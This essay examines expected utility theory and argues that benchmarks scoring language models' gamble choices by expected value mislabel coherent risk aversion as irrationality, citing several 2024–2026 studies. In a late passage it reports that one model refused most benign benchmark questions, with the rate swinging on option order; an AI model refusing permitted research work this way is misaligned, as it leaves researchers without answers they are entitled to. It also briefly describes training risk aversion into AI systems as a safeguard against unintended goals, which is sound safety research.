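If the tester states no goal, the best argument for expected value is that risk premiums shrink quickly as the stakes get smaller, and $100 is small compared with most people's wealth. Suppose someone has $50,000 and their utility is the logarithm of total wealth. The flip leaves them with either $50,000 or $50,100, and its certainty equivalent is only 2.5 cents below its expected value of $50. They would therefore give up at most 2.5 cents of expected value to avoid the risk, whereas taking the $40 gives up $10.

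The economist Matthew Rabin (2000) proved a general result of this kind, known as the calibration theorem, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. In the standard example, a person shows what looks like ordinary caution by refusing, at every level of wealth, a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. If this person maximises the expected utility of total wealth and has a concave utility function, they must also refuse every 50–50 bet that risks $1,000, however large the prize.

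To see why, divide wealth into blocks of $110. Refusing the small bet at wealth w means that the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Since u is concave, the last $100 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $110. So each block of $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it. Let the block just below the person's current wealth be worth 1 unit of utility. All the blocks above it, added together, are worth at most

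10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10

Going down, each block is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the block above it. Losing nine blocks, or $990, therefore costs at least

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸ ≈ 13.6

No prize can make up for that.

Refusing the small bet "at every level of wealth" is a strong assumption, but a weaker assumption gives nearly as strange a result. Suppose the person refuses it only when their wealth is between $1,000 below and $10,000 above its current level. By the same arithmetic, they must still refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss for any prize up to about $2.3 million.

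Hardly anyone would defend that refusal. So an expected-utility maximiser who cares about total wealth and behaves sensibly when the stakes are large should be close to risk-neutral when they are small. With logarithmic utility, for example, someone refuses the $100/$110 bet only if their total wealth is less than $1,100.

The argument assumes that utility depends on total wealth, which the axioms do not require. They apply to whatever we choose to count as outcomes, and the √x chooser applied its utility function to the amount won, without adding existing wealth. The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied to Rabin along these lines. Laura Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006) summarises their reply as the claim that the problem affects the expected utility of wealth but not of income. Critics answer that valuing gains and losses separately from total wealth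 departs from expected utility theory and is a central idea of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose. Either way, the √x chooser's answers remain coherent, but it is hard to see why anyone with savings would have that utility function.

People tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles. Expected utility theory rules out this combination but doesn't determine which attitude should change, as Johanna Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the abstract of a Global Priorities Institute seminar talk. A tester who marks every refusal of a small gamble as an error has assumed that the caution over small sums is the mistake.

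It is also unclear what "total wealth" means for a language model, which has no bank balance and won't be paid the prize. The model might answer as if the prize were the only money it will ever have, as a typical person would, or on behalf of the user. Rabin's argument applies if the model answers for someone with ordinary savings, but not if the prize is the only money, because $100 is then not a small stake. A tester could settle this by specifying the chooser's wealth, though the model might ignore it, as many models did in the St Petersburg experiments.

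### Repeated bets

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. They could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but offered to take 100 such bets.

The package looks very good. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational*, puts its average gain at $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall at about 1 in 2,300. He quotes Kahneman's view that it is "so attractive that no sane person would reject it".

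Samuelson thought his colleague was being inconsistent. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the package, from $9,900 poorer than he is now to $19,800 richer. Then he would refuse the hundredth bet however the first 99 turned out, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. A low probability of loss isn't enough to justify taking the package, because the loss could be as large as $10,000.

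For example, a chooser with utility −e^(−0.005x), where x is its gain or loss in dollars, has the same absolute risk aversion at every level of wealth. It refuses the single bet and would pay about $165 to avoid the package of 100. It satisfies all four axioms, but it is one of the extremely cautious choosers in Rabin's theorem. Stefánsson reports that Rabin called such implications of expected utility theory "ludicrous" and took them as a reason to doubt the theory.

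The colleague's answers could still be consistent if his willingness to bet changes with his wealth. Suppose that he counts each dollar above his present wealth as 1 unit of utility and each dollar below it as 2.5. A single bet is then worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25

so he refuses it. Two bets together are worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = 25

so he accepts them. He would refuse a single bet today but accept one after winning $200, so Samuelson's proof doesn't apply to him. Samuelson allowed for cases like this in a footnote, and Stephen Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, later showed that accepting a long series of individually unacceptable bets can be consistent with expected utility theory.

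That example depends on a sharp bend in the utility function at the colleague's present wealth. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Karl Whelan (2024) considered smooth utility functions whose absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises. He found that the wealth needed to accept a package of bets tends to increase with the number of bets. In one of his cases, a person with $1,719 and a relative risk aversion of 1.5 would accept twelve bets that each lose $100 or gain $110, but would prefer six.

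Samuelson's argument is also open to a philosophical objection. Stefánsson shows that the step from "he would refuse the hundredth bet however the first 99 turned out" to "he prefers 99 bets to 100" requires a principle only slightly weaker than the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence. Someone who thinks, like Buchak, that the overall spread of results matters has reason to reject that principle. On this view, refusing one bet and accepting 100 can be rational even without an unusual utility function.

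Repetition is better used to divide a risk into smaller ones. Samuelson suggested his colleague should have asked for 100 bets at a hundredth of the size, each winning $2 or losing $1. The average gain is still $50, as for the single large bet, and the most he could lose is $100. The cautious chooser that would pay $165 to avoid 100 full-size bets values these 100 small ones at $49.44. If a test describes many small independent bets like these, expected value is a good approximation for almost any reasonable utility function.

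A model asked about the same bet in 100 separate conversations faces a single bet each time, not a package of 100, unless the tester describes the other 99 and explains that the payoffs add up.

### Bets that compound

Repetition can even make expected value a worse guide if the stakes depend on earlier results. Suppose a bettor has a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet and can stake any share of their wealth in each round. Staking everything multiplies average wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per round, and no other stake gives a higher average. After ten rounds, the average is about 6.2 times the starting wealth. But the bettor loses everything unless they win all ten rounds, which happens 0.6% of the time. The whole average comes from that outcome, which leaves them with 1,024 times their starting wealth.

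The Kelly rule is a popular alternative. It picks the share f that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth:

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

For an even-money bet, the solution is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Average wealth after ten rounds (start = 1) | Median wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
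| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 38% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% |

With fixed stakes, results add up, and over many bets the average result per bet becomes a reliable guide to the total. When the bettor stakes a share of current wealth, results multiply. Over many rounds, the growth rate of the bettor's wealth settles near the average logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies it. That average can be low or negative even if the average payoff in money is high.

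It would be a mistake to mark only the Kelly answer correct. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, objected to treating the Kelly rule as right for every utility function. The rule almost certainly leaves a bettor richer in the long run than a different fixed share would, but it doesn't necessarily maximise their expected utility. In this game, a bettor whose utility is the square root of total wealth should stake about 38% each round, and one with a relative risk aversion of 2 should stake about 10%. A risk-neutral bettor should stake everything, even though they will almost certainly go broke.

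### Choosing for someone else

A language model acting as an agent usually makes choices with someone else's money, so the right attitude to risk depends on whose money it is. Stefánsson's example is a laptop warranty, which normally costs more than it pays out on average. A firm that buys 100 laptops will almost certainly save money by declining the warranty, but a person who buys one may reasonably pay for it if they couldn't easily afford a replacement.

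Pensions raise the same issue with more at stake. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces a comparison of model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. An aggressive portfolio, with 80% in stocks, would have turned $10,000 into $892,028, with a largest loss of 44.4%. A conservative one would have reached $389,519, with a largest loss of 14.0%. A large investor with decades to recover can focus on the average, but someone about to retire on a single pension has good reason to care more about the loss.

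Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI agent. A "proxy agent" represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude to risk that its developers set, or at least limit, to get good results, and users choose among the available tools as they would among investment funds. A proxy agent that takes the $40 for a cautious user has done what it should, but a tester who scores by expected value would mark it wrong.

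(Clatterbuck and colleagues often write as if maximising expected utility meant being risk-neutral. They treat attitude to risk as something separate from utility, and acknowledge in a footnote that expected utility theory can also represent risk aversion.)

Often the agent won't know the user's attitude to risk. Buchak argues that we should then choose as if the person had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but doesn't need it to have the belts repaired and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues question this asymmetry, because depriving someone of a good chance of a gain can also harm them. A financial adviser who is too cautious costs the client future income, and it isn't obvious why that matters less than losing savings. Neither argument makes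 risk neutrality the default.

The strongest case for risk neutrality comes from looking at many users together. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma contrasts an individual's perspective with an aggregate one that covers all the choices made by a type of artificial agent. The person in a self-driving car faces one journey, while a regulator may care about the total effect of millions of journeys. Which perspective to adopt depends on whom the agent stands in for. Thoma calls this question the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022).

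Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents that repeatedly face the same kind of choice. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but would accept 100 of them, so automation could make risk aversion less sensible. (The average gain is $125 per toss, although they give it as $250.) But this argument holds only if the results are independent and someone receives the total. If 100 copies of a model all bet the same way on one event, they win or lose together. And if each copy bets with a different user's savings, the winners' gains don't compensate the losers unless someone shares out the money.

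Developers may also want a model to be risk-averse for safety reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studies training meant to make AI systems risk-averse about resources, in the hope that a system with goals its developers didn't intend would still tend to prefer low-risk, low-reward strategies. If this training succeeded, a test that scores by expected value would rate the model as less rational.

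### When an expected-value key is defensible

A tester can defend an answer key based on expected value if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The tester tells the model to maximise expected payoff, in those words, and reports the score as performance on that task.
- The tester specifies the chooser's total wealth, the stakes are small compared with it, and it is reasonable to assume that the chooser cares only about total wealth.
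- The model chooses a package of many independent bets with fixed stakes, the results add up, and the chooser could comfortably afford a bad run.
- The model acts for a specified person or organisation that has good reason to be risk-neutral about sums of this size.

The last three conditions justify only approximate risk neutrality, so the options' expected values should also differ by more than any plausible risk premium. For the person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, a choice between the flip and a sure $40 easily meets this requirement. A choice between the flip and a sure $49.99 doesn't, because this person would be right to take the sure amount.

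In its usual form, the $40 item meets none of the four conditions. It includes no goal, level of wealth, further bets or person to act for, so a tester who marks the $40 answer wrong has to assume one of these without telling the model.

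## Why choosing by expected value does not show coherent preferences

A model would be VNM-rational about money if, in every possible choice between money lotteries, it took the option with the higher expected value and was indifferent when the expected values were equal. It would satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function linear in money. This leaves aside lotteries with an infinite expected value, such as the St Petersburg game.

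No test can show that a model always chooses by expected value. A test covers a limited set of lotteries, in a particular format, with prizes in a particular good, usually money or points. A tester who infers coherent preferences from a high EV-agreement score assumes that the model would choose the same way with different lotteries, formats or goods. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the score is perfect.

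### From a few choices to all of them

A risk-neutral chooser offered either a sure $20 or a coin flip that pays $100 on heads takes the flip, which is worth $50 on average. A chooser whose utility is the square root of the payoff also takes the flip, because its expected utility is 5 and the utility of $20 is 4.47. The two choose differently only if the sure amount is between $25 and $50. If the options in a test always differ widely in expected value, many risk-averse choosers will also get full marks.

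Those choosers are coherent, but an incoherent one can also get a perfect score. For example, a chooser with linear utility might take probabilities up to 50% at face value but treat an 80% chance as if it were 70%. Between a coin flip and a sure amount, it always picks the option with the higher expected value, so a test made up only of such choices cannot detect its incoherence. Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio pair can. In the first choice, the chooser values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,800, so it takes the sure 3,000 instead. In the second, it values a 20% chance of 4,000 at 800 and a 25% chance of 3,000 at 750, so it takes the chance of 4,000. No utility function fits both choices.

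*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a large study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), used only gambles with even odds and so has this limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. In the basic item, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise nothing) and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens have no value outside the game. The researchers offered a model each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and fitted a curve to the share of sure choices. The model's certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

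A tester learns much more from such a ladder of sure amounts than from the $20 item. The √x chooser's certainty equivalent for this gamble is 5 tokens, so it would take the sure option on almost every rung, while a risk-neutral chooser would switch at 10.

OpenAI's full-size models moved towards risk neutrality on this ladder, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions moved less steadily. GPT-5.4 nano was still at 7.06, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were close to risk-neutral.

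Mikaelson and colleagues treat a certainty equivalent of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. This seems to be because the sure amounts are whole numbers. A model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens, but a sure 10 to the gamble, gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. If that is what happened, these models took the sure option when the expected values were equal.

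### When the expected values are equal

Marks and Vollberg (2026) show the same tendency directly in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They gave nine chat models choices between sure amounts and 50–50 gambles, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five models followed expected value closely, taking the gamble 94.3% to 99.9% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 0.2% to 10.0% of the time when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, eight of the nine models took the gamble only 10.8% to 38.1% of the time, while GPT-4o mini took it 56.6% of the time.

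In a second task, models decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall by stated percentages. The possible gain equalled the possible loss in 184 of 1,350 trials. In three of the six combinations of model and format, the model never bought the stock in those trials.

An EV-agreement score usually leaves ties out, because neither answer is wrong. But several quite different choosers would behave this way:

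- A chooser may be indifferent at a tie and simply have a habit of naming the safe option. It satisfies the axioms.
- A chooser may have a slightly concave utility function. It also satisfies the axioms, but it would turn down some gambles with a slightly higher expected value.
- A chooser may rank lotteries by expected value and strictly prefer the safer one whenever there is a tie. This violates continuity. Such a chooser prefers a sure £5 to a 50% chance of £10, but prefers any chance above 50% to the sure £5, so no probability makes the two equally good.

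Telling the three choosers apart requires gambles that are only slightly better than a tie. In the stock task, the smallest possible advantage was about 11%, such as a 10% gain against a 9% loss. All three choosers could get full marks on a test like that, including the one whose choices no utility function fits.

(Marks and Vollberg call an agent that maximises expected value "canonically rational", and contrast it with one that follows a user's own non-linear preferences. Non-linear utility is compatible with the axioms, so the contrast is too strong, but their measurements don't depend on it.)

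### Larger stakes

A model can also follow expected value at some stakes but not at others. Mikaelson and colleagues gave six models dollar gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value, and the model compared it with 41 sure amounts between those two payoffs. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so the model didn't need to calculate it.

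| Model | Share of expected value given up to avoid the gamble, at $10 | At $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |
| Qwen3 8B | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk-neutral on the token ladder. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that stable, risk-neutral answers there are "insufficient evidence" that a model maximises expected value as a general policy. They give the example of a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model on a small sum and may be disappointed when it takes over the full portfolio.

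They describe these models as inconsistent across stakes, meaning that the risk premium changes as a share of the gamble's expected value. This is compatible with the axioms, since a single curved utility function can produce rising caution. For gambles of this shape, a square-root utility over the amount won gives a premium of 6.7% at every stake, and a logarithm gives 13.4%. A function that curves slightly less than the square root for small amounts and slightly more than the logarithm for large ones would give a premium that rises from about 5% to about 15%, as it did for Gemini and Claude Opus 5. The logarithm of total wealth would be enough to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's pattern. Someone with $6 million and that utility function would give up almost nothing at $10 and 8% at $10 million.

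To find out whether one utility function fits all of the model's answers in between, a tester would have to estimate that function from the model's choices. The trend towards caution at higher stakes doesn't by itself count against coherence, but a tester who saw only the $10 gambles would have had no sign of it.

### From one format to another

Coherent preferences also have to stay the same when the wording changes, and Mikaelson and colleagues tested this more thoroughly than most. They changed the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. They also wrote 37 versions of the prompt with the same content in different styles, including legalese, a game show and a detective novel. In another 31 versions, they added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday" or a remark that the user's financial adviser would review the answer.

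The table gives their results for four recent models, in tokens. The first row shows the spread of the certainty equivalent across repeated runs of the same prompt. The other rows show how far the certainty equivalent moved between versions.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
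| Wording | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| One sentence added | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

Higher numbers mean less stable answers, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes it as substantially more stable than the others. The rows for wording and added sentences cover only the 80% of versions that agreed most closely, so a few versions could still have changed the answer where the value is zero.

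For three of the models, this is good evidence that they have a settled answer to this question. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this is because newer models increasingly solve such problems by calculating the expected value and picking the larger number. A calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. As evidence, they note that early GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together, and when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare.

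On this explanation, the stability comes from a procedure and need not reflect any deeper attitude to risk. It would then hold only where the model uses that procedure. For example, a model might calculate expected value whenever a prompt contains probabilities and payoffs, but choose in another way when a user describes the same risk in words.

Models can also give stable answers without maximising expected value. In some of the study's more realistic scenarios, a bad result triggers a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models avoided the gamble in these cases, and their certainty equivalents moved by only 1% to 6% of the ladder when the wording changed. In scenarios where the bad result was a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, models could be equally cautious, but their certainty equivalents moved by 15% to 24%. A model that always applies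 the same rule, including "never risk the disaster", will give stable answers.

(Some of the larger shifts came from adding "your goal is to maximize X" to the prompt. A model should respond to that sentence, because it changes the task.)

Qwen3 8B was close to risk-neutral from $10 to $10 million when the prompt stated the expected value. In a separate test, the prompt left out the expected value, which ranged from $4 to $200, and the model chose the sure amount over a double-or-nothing gamble at every stake level. The tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the change is unclear, but either test alone would have been misleading about the model's attitude to risk.

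### Choosing and pricing

All of these variations ask the model to choose. Asking it to name a price changes the format more, and coherent preferences must stay the same under that change too. Suppose a model is offered an 80% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $40, both with an expected value of $8. It picks the safer bet, but values the safer one at $7 and the riskier one at $9. It then prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to a sure $8, and a sure $8 to the safer bet, which is a cycle.

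Psychologists found this pattern, called preference reversal, in people in the early 1970s. A 2026 experiment found it in four language models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The source is a forum post whose author describes the accompanying paper as a work in progress, so the result needs replication. But the experiment was carefully designed, with a preregistered plan, 25,920 separate calls and a balanced order of options. The main part used 28 pairs of bets, each pairing a safer bet with a riskier one that paid more. For each pair, the author asked the model to choose between the bets in one call and to give a selling price for each bet in two others.

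The main measure is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices rank the two bets differently. In the main prompt format, it was 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The first figure alone is weak evidence, since a model that answered at random would score 50%. But in most of the disagreements, the models chose the safer bet while pricing the riskier one higher. This pattern accounted for 38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points at the lowest settings and 25.4 of the 30.7 at the highest.

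The study also reports the minimum share of answers that must conflict, however they are paired. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of the answers must conflict. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest, so noise can't explain most of the effect. More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in every model, which fits other evidence that reasoning models comply with the axioms more often, but much of it remained.

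The post also included eight pairs in which one bet dominated the other. The models were rarely inconsistent on these, so they could evidently compare bets. They contradicted themselves mainly when they had to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize.

A model asked for a "selling price" might bargain by naming a price above what the bet is worth to it, with a larger markup on bets with large prizes. That would produce the same pattern without a cycle in its preferences. Asking instead for the sure amount that is exactly as good as the bet would help to rule this out. A test that includes only choices would still miss the problem, because when the safer bet has the higher expected value, a model that chooses it gets full marks whatever price it would name for the other bet.

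Marks and Vollberg found an even larger effect of format when they asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When models rated each sum in a separate prompt, they gave strong ratings even to small sums. For the two models they studied most closely, GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, the ratings rose roughly as the amount to the power of 0.2. When the same models rated all the sums together, the power was between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings were almost proportional to the amount.

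If one used these ratings as utilities, a 50% chance of £10 would be worth about 31p with a power of 0.2 and about £4.93 with a power of 0.98. The models' choices didn't reflect the strongly curved ratings, so a feeling rating shouldn't count as a utility in the technical sense. But the difference shows how little one can infer about a model's answers in one format from its answers in another.

### From money to other goods

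A model that always maximised expected money could still have incoherent preferences when other goods are involved. It might prefer an hour of computing time to $5, a concert ticket to the hour of computing time, and $5 to the ticket. No choice between money lotteries would reveal this cycle. The axioms require a single utility function over all the outcomes the model compares, and linear utility for money determines only a small part of that function.

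Mikaelson and colleagues didn't ask models to trade one good for another, so their study can't detect cycles like this one. It does show how far attitudes to risk carry over from one kind of outcome to another. They first varied who would receive the tokens, having each of nine models choose for itself, for a human whose preferences it had to estimate, and for another AI system. Five models treated the recipients differently. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a human, and Claude Opus 5's was 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 for all three recipients.

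The axioms allow both kinds of response. Twenty tokens for a user and twenty tokens for the model are different outcomes, and the utility of tokens can curve differently depending on who receives them.

Mikaelson and colleagues also gave the tokens consequences. More tokens might mean more computing power for an AI system, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or $10 per token for a human. Of the 42 comparisons that passed their quality checks, 20 showed a reliable effect, and in 18 of those the choices became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices didn't change with any of the consequences. That is easy to defend when the consequence is money, because the gamble is then worth only $100 on average, a small stake for most people.

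The next test used thirteen realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most of them. The main exception was Claude Opus 5, which was strongly risk-averse in six. In one of these, about the share of decisions an AI system may make without human review, Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 in 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, and wrote, "I don't think expected autonomy is the right thing to optimize here." Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average and chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34.

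A tester who scored this item by expected value would have to assume that more autonomy is always better for whoever the model is choosing for, and that each extra decision is worth as much as the last. The first assumption is reasonable for money but rather doubtful for an AI system's freedom from review.

### The pension fund

One scenario made even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly cautious. In it, the model manages a pension fund for schoolteachers and chooses between two investments for the next ten years. The first has a guaranteed annual return, which varied between prompts. The second returns either 12% or 2% a year, with equal probability.

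In several replies, models chose a guaranteed 5% or 5.5% over the gamble, whose average return is 7%. The stated reason was that the fund's obligations are fixed, so a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them. This is an argument for a concave utility function. If utility depends on the fund's final value and relative risk aversion is 3, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed return of about 4.8%, so choosing a guaranteed 5% is coherent.

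The expected value in this scenario also depends on whether the tester averages annual returns or final values. The average of the two annual returns is 7%. But over ten years, each dollar grows to either $3.11 or $1.22, for an average of $2.16, which a safe fund would need a guaranteed annual return of about 8% to match. If the safe fund instead returns 7.5%, it has the higher expected return, but the risky fund has the higher expected final value. A tester must therefore decide which quantity to average before marking either choice as a departure from expected-value maximisation.

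Some of the models averaged final values. Mikaelson and colleagues marked these calculations as errors in their first check but later counted them separately. They found 82 replies that used a quantity specific to the scenario, such as compounded wealth or expected log utility, and 74 of these were about the pension fund.

The same problem affects any good without a natural unit. Other scenarios measured success by test scores, user satisfaction or a biodiversity index. As in the umbrella example, a different scale that ranks the outcomes in the same order might change which option has the highest average.

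### One procedure, applied more often

Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families to find out why newer models choose by expected value more often. They examined all 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of those in which it chose the higher. The replies came from the realistic scenarios and from a version of the token gamble with money attached. Two language models from other developers classified the reasons given in each reply, with the identity of the model that wrote it withheld.

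Miscalculation explained few of the departures from expected-value maximisation. It accounted for at most 5% of any model's departures, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of their departures. Older models often worked out the expected value and then chose against it because of details in the scenario.

In six of the seven model families, the newer model departed from expected value less often than the older one. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from the older model to the newer one in all seven families. The largest increase was from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

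This supports the view that newer models apply one procedure more consistently, although it relies on the models' written explanations, which Mikaelson and colleagues caution may not reflect how a model decided. Applying one procedure helps coherence, because a model that always ranks options by the same average can't produce a cycle among them. But some of the details that newer models ignore are good reasons for caution, so the drop in departures isn't simply an improvement in rationality. An older model that considers the teachers' pensions and takes the safe fund may be choosing as coherently as a newer one that considers only the 7%.

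Claude Opus 5 departs from the trend. It was more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios than in bare gambles of the same size. Some of its variation tracks differences in what is at stake, which is compatible with a coherent utility function. Its sensitivity to option order and presentation on the token ladder is harder to reconcile with one. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the analysis. On the autonomy question, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

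Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate a model's attitude to risk from the marginal utility of the good (how much an extra unit is worth). Someone who prefers a small certain sum to a chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have little use for the large sum. Expected utility theory represents both by the curvature of u, so a test of the four axioms doesn't need to distinguish them. The distinction matters more when a model does maximise the average. Mikaelson and colleagues observe that models often seem to treat the amount of a good as if it were its utility. A tester who treats the dollar amounts in a question as utilities makes the same mistake, so a model that makes it will agree with the tester's answer key.

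## Studies that score rationality by expected value

Several published studies treat the option with the higher average payoff as the rational one. In some, this assumption affects only the wording, and the findings hold if "rational" is replaced with "expected-value-maximising". In others, it is built into the score, so a chooser can lose points despite satisfying all four axioms. In still others, the measurements don't depend on any assumption about attitudes to risk, but the conclusions do.

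### Where the wording is wrong

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, studied how inducing emotions in small open models changes their decisions. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. They write in the introduction that models with reasoning switched on default to maximising expected gains "as prescribed by EUT" (expected utility theory). The theory prescribes maximising expected utility, which is equivalent to maximising expected gains only for a risk-neutral chooser.

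The study's own test of the axioms doesn't make this mistake. It has a separate part for each axiom:

| Axiom | What the model must do | What counts as a pass | Does the prompt state a goal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Make the same choice twice with the options in both orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow | The same answer both times | Not necessarily |
| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs, such as lying, staying silent or telling the truth when a life is at stake | No cycle | Not necessarily |
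| Continuity | Choose between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, for p from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 | A single switch between the two | Yes, to maximise monetary gain |
| Independence | Choose between two lotteries, then again after the tester mixes both with the same third lottery | The same preference both times | Yes, to maximise monetary gain |

None of these rules gives credit for maximising expected value. On the continuity item, a risk-neutral chooser switches at p = 50% and the chooser with √x utility at about 57%, and both pass. The main result, that models comply with the axioms more often when they reason first, therefore doesn't depend on risk neutrality.

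The tests are rather easy to pass, though. A model that picks between the options at random avoids a cycle three times out of four. A chooser that refuses any risk of getting the $10 takes the sure $20 at every p below 100%. It passes the continuity test because it switches only once, but it violates continuity because no p below 100% makes the gamble as good as the $20. In the sample item for independence, one option pays $30 with a 67% chance and the other pays $20 with the same chance, and both pay $10 otherwise. The first dominates the second, so anyone who prefers more money answers correctly, including someone who would violate independence by switching on a common-ratio pair.

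Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning "often fail to satisfy even basic rationality requirements". Because the tests are easy, failing them is good evidence for that conclusion, but passing them is weaker evidence that the reasoning models have coherent preferences over lotteries in general.

Another part of the study measured attitude to risk without giving the model a goal. The model chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning and an expected value 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble where their expected values were equal. This measurement is precise because, if utility is a power of the payoff, xᵃ, a chooser that follows expected value on every item must have an exponent a between about 0.96 and 1.04.

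The model almost stopped gambling when a prompt told it to act afraid. Under expected-value scoring, this would count as a collapse of rationality, but a chooser who maximises expected √x would also refuse every gamble in the set. Performance on the axiom tests declined only modestly under induced emotions. Tak and colleagues distinguish between an emotion that makes preferences incoherent and one that changes what a coherent chooser wants, a distinction that the phrase "as prescribed by EUT" blurs.

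The same study also found evidence of incoherence unrelated to risk in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which follows expected value almost perfectly in another task. Asked about ordinary goods such as a mug or a notebook, the model would pay up to $7.89 on average to buy one, but would accept as little as $5.17 to sell one. If the model acted on these prices, a trader could profit by repeatedly selling it an item for $7 and buying it back for $6. Tak and colleagues suggest that, when asked to sell, the model gives a fair price instead of its own valuation.

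*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar mistake about people when it calls choosing the gamble with the highest expected value "the rational action". The study had models from 2024 predict people's choices between gambles. The choices came from 9,831 problems in a large public dataset, with at least 15 participants per problem.

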